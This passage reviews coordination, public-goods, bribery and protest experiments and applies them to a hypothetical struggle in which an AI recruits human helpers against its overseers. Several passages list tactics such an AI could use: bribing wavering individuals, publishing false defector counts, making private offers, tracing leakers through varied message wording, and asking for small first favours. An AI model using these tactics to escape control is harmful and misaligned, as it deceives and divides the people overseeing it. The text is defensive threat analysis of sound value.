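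Pairs did much better. Ninety per cent of students who kept the same partner reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Efforts showed no clear trend among students who changed partners every round.

Group size may matter so much here because choosing 7 in a larger group requires more confidence in each of the other players. Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, independently. Choosing 7 is better for her than choosing 1 if there is more than a 50 per cent chance that all of them will choose 7. She therefore has to be 50 per cent sure of a single partner, but about 95 per cent sure of each of 14 others.

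Some jobs in a conflict with an AI would have this structure. If any one of a hundred administrators could let the AI out of a secure network, the loyalty of the other 99 would not prevent it, and reducing the number of people with access would probably help more than encouraging them to trust one another. In most cases, though, loyalty is still worthwhile if some people defect. In the running example, when the AI starts with an even chance of winning, about a third of the group can defect before loyalty stops being worthwhile.

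A later experiment by the same team is closer to that case. Groups of nine played a similar game in which a player's earnings depended on the group's median effort, so one person making little effort couldn't ruin the result for everyone. With minor exceptions, each group settled on its first-round median within five or ten rounds. If loyalty depends on a large share of people rather than everyone, early impressions of what others are doing may decide the outcome long before anyone has good evidence about the AI.

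Large groups can coordinate better if they start small. The economist Roberto Weber built groups of twelve by starting with pairs and adding people. Growing gradually helped groups keep their efforts up, but only when newcomers had seen the record of earlier rounds. Some groups developed an odd norm of lowering the minimum effort by one each time somebody joined.

Coordination is also easier when people know each other. The economist Chris Starmer and his co-authors measured how close the members of real groups felt to one another, then had them play weak-link games. Very cohesive groups were very likely to reach the better outcomes, and a pre-registered replication supported the link. This was apparently because members expected more of each other, not because they cared more about each other's earnings. *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games* (Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis,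 2025) found that groups coordinated better when members bargained over their joint earnings instead of splitting them equally, because members can use bargaining to discipline those who contribute little.

A team of engineers who have worked together for years resembles these cohesive groups, but a million strangers don't.

### When a wrong guess costs more

Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, compared three stag hunts for two players. Students played in cohorts of eight, changing partners over 75 rounds. The payoffs, in cents, were:

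| Game | Partner hunts stag: stag / hare | Partner hunts hare: stag / hare |
|---|---|---|
| High cost of a wrong guess | 45 / 35 | 0 / 40 |
| Medium cost | 45 / 40 | 0 / 20 |
| Low cost | 45 / 42 | 0 / 12 |

In all three games, hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 80 per cent likely to do the same. Although the games share this threshold, people played them differently. The more players lost by guessing wrong about their partner, the more reliably the cohorts moved to hunting hare, which is the risk-dominant choice but leaves both players worse off than if both hunted the stag.

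This bears on a bidding war between an AI and a human government. A person in the running example gains 65p − 40 by defecting, if we ignore her own effect on the odds. If the AI doubled its expected reward to 50 and the government responded by doubling the sanction to 80, she would gain 130p − 80. The threshold p* would still be 0.615, but everyone would lose twice as much by being on the wrong side. If people behaved like these students, they would then settle more quickly on the risk-dominant choice. Defection is the risk-dominant choice when p₀, the AI's chance of winning if nobody defects, is above about 0.44.

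### How people judge an uncertain opponent

Global games theory predicts that when people have slightly different information about an opponent's strength, a group will switch from one choice to the other at a single threshold. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tested this in the laboratory in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*. According to their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), they ran 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, each with 15 students, who earned about €14 to €22 on average for up to two hours.

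In each session, 15 students chose repeatedly between a sure payment and a gamble. The gamble paid an amount Y, between 10 and 90, if enough of them took it and nothing otherwise. Fewer people were needed when Y was larger. In most sessions, the gamble needed ten people when Y was 40 and five when Y was 60. Everyone knew Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each student saw a private estimate of Y that could be off by up to 10.

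Taking the gamble is like staying loyal, since it is worthwhile only if enough others do the same. The table shows the value of Y at which groups in those sessions began to succeed:

| Sure payment | Lowest Y at which all gain by gambling | Prediction of global games theory | Observed, Y public | Observed, Y private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 44 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 64 | 52.8 | 54.7 |

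The theory correctly predicted the direction of most changes. People were more cautious when the sure payment was higher or when more of them had to take the gamble for it to succeed. But the theory predicted less cooperation than occurred, especially in the bottom row, where groups cooperated almost as soon as they stood to gain from it.

In the running example, the theory predicts that people will abandon loyalty once p₀ passes about 0.44, although joint loyalty remains stable up to 0.615. If they exceeded the predicted threshold by the same proportion as these students did with public information, they would stay loyal until p₀ was between 0.47 and 0.58. The upper end of that range is doubtful because no group in the experiment settled on a point where success needed more than 12 of its 15 members, and in the running example loyalty needs that large a share once p₀ reaches about 0.55.

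Heinemann and colleagues found that choices in the public sessions fitted a belief that each other player would take the gamble with a probability of about two-thirds. They arrived at this figure after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data. If it is right, people are more optimistic about one another than is assumed in the cruder method described by Morris and Shin, which treats every share of cooperators as equally likely.

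Making Y public mattered less than the theory might suggest. When Y was public, groups cooperated at values about 2.5 points lower than when it was private, and outcomes were no harder to predict. This is mildly reassuring for a government deciding whether to publish honest estimates of an AI's strength, but the students in the experiment knew that the public number was always true.

### Why contributions decay

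Volunteers in prisoner's dilemma experiments usually cooperate a good deal at first and then less and less, whereas theory predicts that selfish people will defect from the start.

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, designed an experiment to find out why. Students in groups of four each had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 to every member, so contributing one cost the giver 0.6 and earned the group 1.6. The students filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A random draw then selected one member of each group to contribute according to her table, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

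Half of the participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About a third gave nothing whatever the others did. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and tightened the definitions of the types. They classified roughly three in five people as conditional cooperators and about one in five as free riders. Hardly anyone gave a fixed positive amount regardless of what others gave. The mix may vary between countries. FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, a record of replications, lists a 2009 study in which Herrmann and Thöni found a similar share of conditional cooperators in Russia but a different distribution of the other types.

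Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, studied why cooperation declines even if most people will reciprocate. They had 140 students in Zurich fill in the same kind of table and also play ten rounds in groups that changed every time. Before seeing each round's result, the students guessed what the others would give. Contributions fell in all six sessions and were below the students' guesses in almost every round.

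Contributions fell because people matched one another imperfectly. Suppose everyone expects the others to give what they gave last time, and gives 80 per cent of that. A group that starts at 10 tokens each is down to 8 in the second round, 6.4 in the third and about 1.3 in the tenth. Nobody in this group is a free rider, and everybody would have given more if the others had. The real students changed their expectations more gradually, taking a weighted average of their old guess and the latest result, but their contributions fell for the same reason. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that contributions would fall even without any free riders.

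Learning to be selfish doesn't explain the decline so well. James Andreoni found in 1988 that contributions recovered when he restarted the game with the same people, who can't have forgotten what they had learned. But confusion may explain part of the behaviour. When researchers told volunteers that their groupmates were computers, which can't benefit from anyone's generosity, the types appeared in about the same proportions as with human groupmates. Some apparent reciprocity may therefore come from people who wrongly think they earn more by matching others.

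In the prisoner's dilemma with an AI, the mix of types both helps and hurts cooperation compared with what theory predicts. A group with many conditional cooperators can hold together at a p₀ of 0.65, where every selfish member would defect. But if there are small ways of helping the AI, such as hedging, many conditional cooperators will be a little less loyal than they believe the others to be. In each round, they then find the others slightly less loyal than they expected and become less willing to cooperate themselves.

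The experimenters also announced total contributions after every round. Nobody could announce how many people had secretly helped an AI, so people's estimates of that number might fall more slowly than in the laboratory, or might be based on rumours.

### Thresholds and the size of the risk

In the token game, a small contribution always produces a small benefit, but a dike that is too low is useless. In 2000, Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks published a meta-analysis of experiments on goods that, like the dike, are provided only if contributions reach a threshold, along with a new experiment of their own. They studied the effect of the step return, which is the total value of the good to the group divided by its cost. Tabarrok's $800 project, worth $1,000 to the group, has a step return of 1.25. Groups contributed more when the step return was higher. Refunding contributions to failed projects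 also helped, as the theory of assurance contracts suggests.

The experiment with the clearest parallel to a shared catastrophe is the collective-risk game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008. Each of six students started with €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they all lost their remaining money with a probability that varied between treatments. Ten groups played each version:

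| Chance of losing everything if the target is missed | Expected money if nobody gives | Money if all give equally and reach the target | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The middle and bottom rows are unsurprising, because those groups had nothing to gain on average by reaching the target. The top row is more worrying, because half the groups failed, though they came close, even when every member could have expected five times as much money from joint success as from joint inaction. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, a 2026 paper that tests AI systems in games of this type, gives a similar figure for humans, who reach the threshold in 50 to 60 per cent of trials when the risk is high.

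Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues (2011) tested whether non-binding pledges would help groups like Milinski's, whose students couldn't talk. They used the same target, groups of six and a 50 per cent risk, but fixed the first three rounds so that members started out equal in some groups and unequal in others. Among the equal groups, five of ten succeeded without pledges and seven of ten with them. Among the unequal groups, pledges raised the number from two to six. With ten groups in each treatment, the difference between five and seven could easily be chance, but the improvement in the unequal groups is harder to attribute to chance.

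This result is in tension with the earlier point that a defector has every reason to declare loyalty. Pledges in these games may work more by showing people what share the others think is fair than by proving anyone's honesty. Members could also compare each pledge with what the person later gave, which they could seldom do with a pledge of loyalty.

### Not knowing where the threshold is

Milinski's students knew they needed exactly €120. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) had groups of ten try to avert a catastrophe under different kinds of uncertainty. Cooperation was strong when the players knew they needed 150 units. It continued when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, but collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

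A made-up example shows why. Suppose a missed threshold costs each person $15, and contributing one more unit costs her $1. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 10 units, another unit within that range cuts the risk of missing it by 10 percentage points, which is worth $1.50 to her. If the range is 100 units wide, another unit cuts the risk by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents. That is less than the $1 it costs her, so the wider range turns the coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

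Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in a second experiment, published in 2014. As this reasoning predicts, they found a dividing line between narrow ranges, where groups often avoided the catastrophe, and wide ranges, where groups almost never did.

*One bad apple spoils the barrel* found a less uniform effect. It compares groups in which only total contributions matter with groups in which every member must reach a minimum. Uncertainty about the threshold mainly harmed groups with an individual minimum, where nobody could make up for a low contributor. It had little effect on contributions when only the total mattered. Non-binding pledges helped both kinds of group.

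Nobody knows how many helpers an AI would need, and plausible estimates vary enormously. Barrett and Dannenberg's results therefore suggest that appeals to stay loyal "before it is too late" would have little effect on people who are weighing their own interests. A pledge would replace the unknown threshold with a stated number, but signers could still doubt that it was high enough.

### Bonuses for failed projects

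Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas (2017) tested refund bonuses like those in Tabarrok's contract. Groups funded their projects more often with the bonuses than with refunds alone. In work published with Tabarrok in 2021, they paid the bonus only to people who had contributed early, which worked about as well as offering it to everyone and cost less. Bonuses raised the success rate by half or more in some comparisons, and they could pay for themselves even when failed campaigns were counted.

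The experiments support the claim that a bonus helps people coordinate. They also suggest that a loyalty pledge could cost less if it gave bonuses only to people who sign in the first few days, when signing feels riskiest. But laboratory contributors paid immediately, whereas people who sign a loyalty pledge could still break it in secret.

Earlier studies found that people in small groups will agree to bind themselves through institutions, such as sanctions or enforced commitments to cooperate, and that these institutions help. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) increased group size from four to eight or twelve and found that the institutions then almost never formed.

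If people can't agree on an enforced commitment in a group of only twelve, a million people seem unlikely to do so without an outside organiser. The bonus experiments had such an organiser, who set the rules and guaranteed the payments.

### Small stakes and an opponent that doesn't move

Van Huyck's students could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session, and Fischbacher and Gächter's earned about $30 on average. Larger laboratory payments might not have changed behaviour much. In a weak-link experiment that varied the stakes and the number of rounds, players who had tried harder than the group's minimum tended to drop towards it whatever the stakes or number of rounds. But no ethical experiment can offer people a comfortable life under a victorious AI or threaten them with losing everything, and it isn't obvious whether such stakes would make people more selfish or more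 loyal.

Most of the bad results come from later rounds, after people have disappointed one another. A decisive conflict with an AI would happen only once, so first-round behaviour, which is more cooperative, may be the better guide to it. That is little help in weak-link games, where the lowest effort determines the outcome, because first-round efforts vary so much that someone in a large group is almost sure to choose a low one. It may be enough where success requires only a majority to stay loyal. But the period before the conflict could last for years and include many small disappointments, and laboratory experiments are too short to show whether people would stay loyal for a decade and then give up.

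The most serious gap is that no opponent can change the threshold in these games. Milinski's target stayed at €120 however the students played, and the number of people needed for Heinemann's gamble depended on a formula in the instructions. An AI could raise the threshold by getting stronger while people were still deciding, or claim to have raised it. It could publish false figures for the number of defectors, which would matter a great deal if groups settle near their first impressions. It could also learn which members were wavering and target only them.

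That last tactic might cost very little in Van Huyck's game. Suppose a group of 15 had reached the best outcome, with everyone choosing 7 and earning $1.30. A member who dropped to 1 would earn 60 cents less, so an outsider could persuade a selfish member to do it by paying 61 cents. The other 14 would lose $1.20 each in that round, or $16.80 in total, and would probably never trust the group again.

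## Laboratory experiments on bribes and shared responsibility

Nobody in Van Huyck's experiments tried to bribe a member of the group. In other experiments, one volunteer could pay some people at the expense of others, or the rules made it unlikely that any one person's refusal would matter.

### A leader who shares what he takes

A ruler can violate one group's rights and give another group part of the proceeds. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) models the defence of rights as a coordination game among citizens whose interests may differ. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) uses a simple version of his game with a leader and two citizens.

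If the leader leaves both citizens alone, he gets 6 and they get 8 each. He can also take 6 from one of them. Half of that disappears in the process, and he keeps 2 and gives 1 to the other citizen. Resisting costs a citizen 1 and succeeds only if both resist, in which case the leader gets nothing. If he takes from Ann and favours Beth, the citizens' payoffs are:

| | Beth accepts her share | Beth resists |
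|---|---|---|
| Ann gives in | Ann 2, Beth 9 | Ann 2, Beth 8 |
| Ann resists | Ann 1, Beth 9 | Ann 7, Beth 7 |

Beth does better by accepting, whether or not Ann resists, so Ann has no reason to resist either. If the leader had taken 6 from both, they would have been in a stag hunt, getting 2 each if both accepted and 7 each if both resisted. By giving Beth one unit, he makes sure that she won't resist if she is selfish.

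Weingast's solution depends on repetition. Suppose everyone expects that once either citizen gives in, the leader will take from both in every later round. If Beth accepts her share, she gains 2 now but loses 6 in each later round, so she should resist if there is always more than a one-in-four chance of another round. But Cason and Mui point out that repetition also helps the leader. If Beth resists, he can make her the next victim and offer the share to Ann.

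They analysed the choices of 522 students in Australia and the United States, who played about 50 rounds each. In half the treatments, the two citizens could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist before they decided. The table leaves out the first 20 rounds:

| How long groups stayed together | Leader took from someone: no messages / messages | Both citizens resisted a leader who divided them: no messages / messages |
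|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% / 75.3% | 7.1% / 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% / 60.1% | 8.4% / 16.0% |
| A random number, eight on average | 87.9% / 53.2% | 9.5% / 26.9% |
| Fifty rounds | 67.4% / 44.3% | 14.0% / 22.4% |

Leaders relied on dividing the citizens. In the first ten rounds, when leaders took from both citizens, the citizens defeated them 69 per cent of the time. In later rounds, more than 95 per cent of leaders who took anything favoured one of the citizens.

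Repetition helped much less than Weingast's argument suggests. Groups that played for a random number of rounds always had a seven-in-eight chance of another round, far more than one in four. Yet without messages, their leaders took from someone about as often as leaders who met new citizens every round.

Retaliation is one reason. In eight-round games where the leader kept taking from citizens almost to the end, he made the favoured citizen his next victim in eight of nine cases when she alone had resisted in the first round, and in ten of thirteen when both citizens had. Resistance was still worth trying, since favoured citizens had resisted in 26 of the 30 games in which a leader divided the citizens and later gave up.

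Cason and Mui tested the effect of retaliation by reshuffling the citizens' labels every round, so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted him. In the eight-round games, this raised resistance by favoured citizens from 13 to 30 per cent and joint resistance from 8 to 25 per cent. Fear of becoming the next victim had evidently held many people back, but about seven in ten still took the bribe.

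These figures could be too pessimistic about a conflict with an AI, because a favoured citizen in the laboratory only has to stand aside, which would count as loyalty in such a conflict. Some people who would accept money to stand aside might refuse to help an AI. The figures could also be too optimistic, because two citizens are much easier to coordinate than a million.

### Whose promise matters

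The messages helped mainly when they came from the person who had been offered the bribe. Adding up the four treatments with messages gives:

| Who said they would resist | Number of cases | Both resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 2% |
| Only the favoured citizen | 173 | 19% |
| Both | 571 | 59% |

Victims usually said they would resist, but the favoured citizen learned little from this, since victims had an obvious interest in resisting. Favoured citizens said so only about a third of the time. Victims had some reason to believe them when they did, because a selfish citizen in Beth's position gets 9 whatever Ann does and so gains nothing by making a false promise.

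A defector in the running example does gain by lying, so her promise would be weaker evidence than Beth's, and a group that relied on such promises would probably do worse than these students. Results also varied widely across the six sessions in which citizens could send messages and stayed together for fifty rounds. Leaders took from someone in between 10 and 94 per cent of rounds, depending on the session.

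In an earlier experiment, *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007) found that when leaders could read citizens' messages, citizens changed what they wrote and leaders used the messages to choose their victims. An AI that could monitor a group's discussions could also use them to choose victims, and might learn who was most worth bribing.

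### Selling a signature

Economists have also tested schemes in which a monopoly shuts out a rival by signing up customers. In Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011), *Naked exclusion in the lab*, 198 students in Copenhagen played 20 rounds as sellers or buyers. Each seller faced two buyers and needed only one signature to keep the rival out. If the seller succeeded, it got 500 points minus the payments it had made, and each buyer lost 335 points minus any payment she had accepted. If it failed, the seller got 50 points.

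| How the seller made its offers | Success rate | Average total payment when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The same offer to both buyers | 53% | 286 |
| Different offers at the same time | 59% | 254 |
| One buyer at a time, first offer public | 81% | 248 |
| One buyer at a time, first offer secret | 74% | 261 |

In theory, a seller who can offer different buyers different amounts should always succeed, and one who approaches them one at a time should pay almost nothing. But in the laboratory, the first buyer almost never accepted an offer of 35 or less, and sellers offered that buyer about 184 on average, more than half of what the buyer stood to lose.

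So an AI might have to pay its early helpers a good deal more than theory predicts, but it could still pay them much less than the harm it did. In the experiment, sellers who approached buyers openly and one at a time paid about 248 on average, while the two buyers lost 670 between them.

Sellers who could offer the buyers different terms gained no significant advantage unless they also approached the buyers one at a time. When both offers arrived together, sellers who offered one buyer enough to guarantee her signature earned an average of 119 points, compared with 183 for the other sellers. They would usually have earned more by making two moderate offers and hoping that the buyers failed to coordinate. Requiring people to tell their colleagues about an AI's offer before anyone answers it might therefore protect a group more than requiring that everyone receive the same terms.

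Such a requirement would help most if colleagues could also discuss how to respond. In Landeo and Spier's 2009 experiment, communication between buyers made exclusion less likely and led sellers to offer more when the seller had to offer both buyers the same terms. But when buyers could talk, letting the seller offer different terms raised the exclusion rate, and sellers tried to divide buyers more often. Equal treatment therefore seems to matter more in groups that can talk than in Boone's pairs, who could not.

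People outside the group may also help. Landeo and Spier (2012), in *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, added a fourth player to represent the rival that the seller wanted to shut out. This player made no decisions that directly affected the outcome, but buyers coordinated on refusing more often when they could exchange messages with the rival. If an AI tried to recruit some people, the billions of others might similarly encourage them to refuse, but they would have to know whom the AI had approached.

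### Eight people and eight mice

The excuse that one person's help makes no difference is hard to test in a real conflict. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested it by offering each of 252 people, mostly undergraduates, €10 to agree to the gassing of a healthy young laboratory mouse. If someone turned down the money, the mouse would live for about two years in good conditions. Everyone watched a video of the killing procedure before choosing.

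Of these people, 124 each decided the fate of one mouse. The other 128 were in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Every member who agreed to the killing got €10, and all eight mice would die if even one member agreed. The members chose at the same time, without knowing what the others would do.

A significantly larger share of people took the money in the groups than when deciding alone, and every group lost its mice. (The laboratory had bred the mice for research but could not use them, and would otherwise have killed them all. Participants learned this only afterwards, so the experiment saved some mice without their knowing that it would.)

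Beliefs seem to explain much of the difference. People were more willing to take the money when they thought it less likely that all seven others would refuse. Falk and colleagues asked about these beliefs after people had chosen, so some answers may have been excuses. But in a second experiment, observers who had no choice of their own to excuse made very similar predictions.

In that second experiment, people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer, rather than deciding about mice. They again chose more selfishly in groups. When they played a second time, those in groups became even more selfish, while those who decided alone donated about as often as before. In groups whose members chose in turn, hardly anyone refused the money after learning that an earlier member had taken it.

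The excuse was largely true for these volunteers. If each of the other seven is as likely to take the money as to refuse it, the chance that all seven refuse is one in 128. A member who takes the money therefore has a one in 128 chance of causing the deaths of eight mice. That is one-sixteenth of a mouse on average, compared with a whole mouse for someone deciding alone. A person who cares only about consequences has good reason to behave differently in the two situations.

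A defector's excuse that she is replaceable may be much weaker, because so many people would be harmed if her choice did decide the outcome. The mouse experiment can't show whether people would use the same excuse if their expected harm to others remained large, but it does suggest that many would stop looking for other reasons to refuse once they felt replaceable.

An AI could make people feel that their own help isn't decisive by recruiting more of them than it needed, or by publicising the first person to accept. Firing squads work on a similar principle, as Falk and colleagues note, because no member can be sure that his shot was necessary, and some squads include a gun loaded with a blank. Businesses can produce the same feeling without anyone planning it. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide losses at the energy company Enron, said the company would have found somebody else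 if he had refused, though he added that this didn't excuse him.

Giving each committee member a veto makes the committee more expensive to bribe and would also remove the excuse that refusing is pointless. Falk and colleagues used the opposite rule in their groups, where one person's consent was enough.

### Does trading make people less moral?

Falk and Szech first used the choice between mice and money in a 2013 experiment on markets, *Morals and Markets*. About 46 per cent of people deciding alone let a mouse die for €10. When a seller and a buyer could split €20 by agreeing to let the mouse die, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market, 76 per cent were.

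People in the markets traded for several rounds, while those deciding alone chose once. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir reproduced the difference in behavior and found that repetition could explain it, since people also behaved less morally when they made the choice repeatedly without a market. A larger project published in 2023 combined 45 experiments designed by different research teams and found that competition made people behave only slightly less morally on average. The original difference therefore may not mean that an AI could recruit people more easily by bargaining with them than by making a simple offer.

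The case for a strong market effect is therefore weak. If repetition is what wears people down, an AI that kept renewing its offer might do better than one that haggled over the price. A single refusal would then be weak evidence that a person would keep refusing.

### Offers made in private

Companies usually negotiate contracts in private, and *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust* (Landeo, 2015) gives this as one reason to study them in the laboratory. An AI trying to recruit people would have even more reason for secrecy, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether secrecy would help it.

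In Landeo and Spier's experiment, secret offers made it harder for the seller to exclude its rival profitably. Boone and colleagues found that hiding the first buyer's terms from the second did not significantly change the seller's success rate. But in other sessions, where buyers had already played the game with equal offers, approaching them one at a time raised the success rate only if the first buyer's terms were secret.

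An AI could hide whom it had approached as well as the terms it had offered. Boone's second buyer always knew whether the first had signed, and Cason and Mui's citizens always knew which of them the leader had favoured, so the victim could ask for a promise from the one person whose promise mattered. If an AI approached people privately, their colleagues wouldn't know whom to ask. If they asked everyone to promise, most of the promises might come from people who had never been tempted.

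Private offers also undermine the protection that came from reshuffling the citizens' labels, because an AI that approaches someone directly knows whether she has refused. It may not know whether she has reported the offer. If it sent the same message to a hundred engineers, any of them could report it without being identified. But it could also word each message slightly differently, so that a published copy would identify the person who passed it on. To protect people who report offers, an organisation would have to warn their colleagues without quoting the message.

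## Field evidence from protests and conditional pledges

People deciding whether to join a real protest, unlike volunteers in a laboratory game, have to judge for themselves whether a bigger crowd makes their own presence more or less useful. Researchers have found ways to test which they believe. Organisers have also run real pledges that take effect only if enough people sign, so signers' promises can be compared with what they did. In all these cases people faced a government, a company or a rival movement rather than an AI.

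### The Hong Kong march

*Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) found that students in Hong Kong became less ready to join a protest when they heard that more people would turn out, the opposite of what we would expect if a protest were a stag hunt. Democrats there marched every 1 July against the rule of the Chinese Communist Party. Turnout mattered at these marches, as the government withdrew a security bill after about half a million people joined in 2003.

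A week before the 2016 march, Cantoni and colleagues asked students at one university whether they planned to go, and paid them for accurately guessing how many of the others planned to. About 17 per cent planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers told this figure to a random two-thirds of the students. Those who had guessed too low then expected turnout among the others to be about 4.5 percentage points higher, and those who had guessed too high expected it to be about 9.5 points lower. Two weeks after the march, the researchers asked who had gone. The table covers the 1,234 students who answered all three surveys, and its headcounts are calculated from the published percentages.

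| Guess about others' plans | Learned the true figure? | Students | Marched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | No | 288 | 10 (3.5%) |
| Too low | Yes | 585 | 8 (1.4%) |
| Too high | No | 113 | 1 (0.9%) |
| Too high | Yes | 248 | 18 (7.3%) |

Students became less likely to go when they heard that turnout would be higher than they had expected, and more likely to go when they heard it would be lower. Overall, expecting turnout among the others to be one percentage point higher made a student about 0.55 percentage points less likely to go, though Cantoni and colleagues warn against taking that figure too literally.

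The result depends on just 37 marchers. The fall among students who had guessed too low is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The rise among those who had guessed too high is clearer, but it would have shrunk from 6.4 points to 2.8 if four more of the 113 uninformed students had marched. The students also reported their own attendance. To check whether they were likely to lie, the researchers compared their direct answers to sensitive questions with answers collected by a method that hides what any individual said. Both methods found similar support for Hong Kong's independence, so probably few students were afraid to admit joining a peaceful march. The most obvious biases would also have pushed the result in the other direction. Students who wanted to please the researchers, or who took popularity as a sign that the march was worthwhile, would have been more likely to march after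 learning that it was more popular than they had guessed.

Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons why students might stay away from a large march. Students may have thought the march would reach the number of people it needed without them. They believed that a bigger crowd was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a crackdown. Marching in a small crowd also shows more commitment than marching in a huge one. Students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had thought tended to have friends with stronger anti-authoritarian views, and they may have wanted to impress those friends.

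Cantoni and colleagues expect this effect mainly in long-running movements under governments that tolerate small demonstrations. A single uprising that will either topple a dictator or end in defeat is more likely to be a stag hunt, because a crowd that is too small achieves nothing and leaves its members exposed. A decisive conflict with an AI would be closer to the uprising, while the years of campaigning before it might look more like the marches.

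A student who stayed at home also gave Beijing no help and got no reward from it. In the terms used for a conflict with an AI, that student was still loyal. The student's position is closest to that of the ten engineers who could each shut down a data centre but would each rather leave it to a colleague. The study is therefore good evidence that people free ride on active resistance, but much weaker evidence that they would be more willing to join an AI because others were refusing to.

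### Protests in Germany

*Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) adapted the experiment for 1,510 adults in Germany's four largest cities before the global climate strike of September 2019. Expecting turnout to be one percentage point higher made the average person 0.67 percentage points less likely to go, a slightly larger effect than in Hong Kong. About 11 per cent of the sample joined their local march. If the effect held over a wider range, raising everybody's expectations by ten percentage points would have cut that to roughly 4 per cent. Organisers who publicly predict a large crowd may therefore reduce turnout.

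In the raw survey answers, people who expected more of the others to go to the protest were slightly more likely to go themselves, perhaps because committed protesters know other committed protesters. The negative effect appeared only when the researchers used the randomised information to separate cause from correlation.

In some studies, protest seems to be contagious. Cantoni and colleagues cite research showing that Chilean students protested more when their peers did, and that the spread of a social network in Russia and of mobile phones in Africa raised turnout. These studies can't isolate the effect of expecting a crowd, because people also learn through friends and phones where the protest is and what it is about.

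Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022), in *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, came closer to isolating the effect of expected turnout and found that it depended on who was protesting. They used Facebook advertisements to recruit 1,464 likely protesters before two rallies by the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), in Berlin and Erfurt, and the left-wing counter-protests. They showed each person an expert forecast of each side's turnout, randomly chosen to be high or low (10,000 or 5,000 in Berlin).

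A high forecast for their own side made AfD supporters 6.1 percentage points less likely to say they would go, and supporters of the counter-protests 5.8 points more likely. The evidence on actual attendance is thin. The researchers asked people to send a photo of themselves at the protest, but only a few did in Berlin and nobody did in Erfurt. The photos showed the same pattern as the stated intentions, but even the clearer effect, among supporters of the counter-protests, was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

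Hager and colleagues think social motives explain the difference. The left-wing protesters knew more people who had protested before, and they were more likely to call protests fun. Berlin's nightclubs had joined the counter-protest with electronic music. The counter-protesters could also expect more approval. In a survey of the general public, 43 per cent said they would praise the Berlin counter-protesters, and 20 per cent said they would praise the AfD's protesters. The explanation is tentative because the researchers had not planned these tests in advance. If it is right, news that others are holding firm will encourage people most where holding firm is sociable and respected. It may do less to encourage someone who turns down an AI's offer in private, because nobody is there to join them or praise them.

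Neither side responded to the size of the opposing crowd, but this offers little reassurance that people would ignore news of mass defection to an AI. Each defection would make the AI more likely to win, and so make joining it more attractive, whereas a bigger opposing rally left people's reasons for protesting mostly unchanged.

Learning what others do or are willing to do may also affect easy actions more than demanding ones. *Activating Change* reports an online experiment with nearly 2,000 Indian men on health care fraud during the COVID-19 pandemic. Telling participants about the problem and correcting their belief that few others were willing to act led more of them to sign a petition but had no effect on donations. Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) found in *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders* that news of large climate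 protests made Germans think the movement more effective but didn't change how they planned to vote.

Getting someone to act once may have a more lasting effect. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) used indirect payments to bring Hong Kong students to one protest. The students were more likely to attend another a year later, though their political views had not changed. An AI could exploit the same tendency by asking for a small, harmless-looking favour first.

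### From signing to acting

Many people who intend to do something difficult never do it. In Hong Kong, 17 per cent of the students planned to march and 3 per cent did. A bookseller who was due to lead the march withdrew that morning because he feared for his safety. In the German climate study, 35 per cent of those who answered the first survey were planning or inclined to join their local march, and 11 per cent of those who stayed in the study did so.

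The best-known conditional pledge of recent decades had a similar shortfall, even though a pledge should bind people more tightly than a plan. In 2001, the political scientist Jason Sorens proposed the Free State Project, which asked libertarians to pledge to move to a single American state, where together they might influence its politics. The pledge would take effect only once 20,000 people had signed, and they would then have five years to move. Participants chose New Hampshire in 2003, and the project reached 20,000 signatures in February 2016. By 2022, a year after the deadline, only about 6,000 people had moved.

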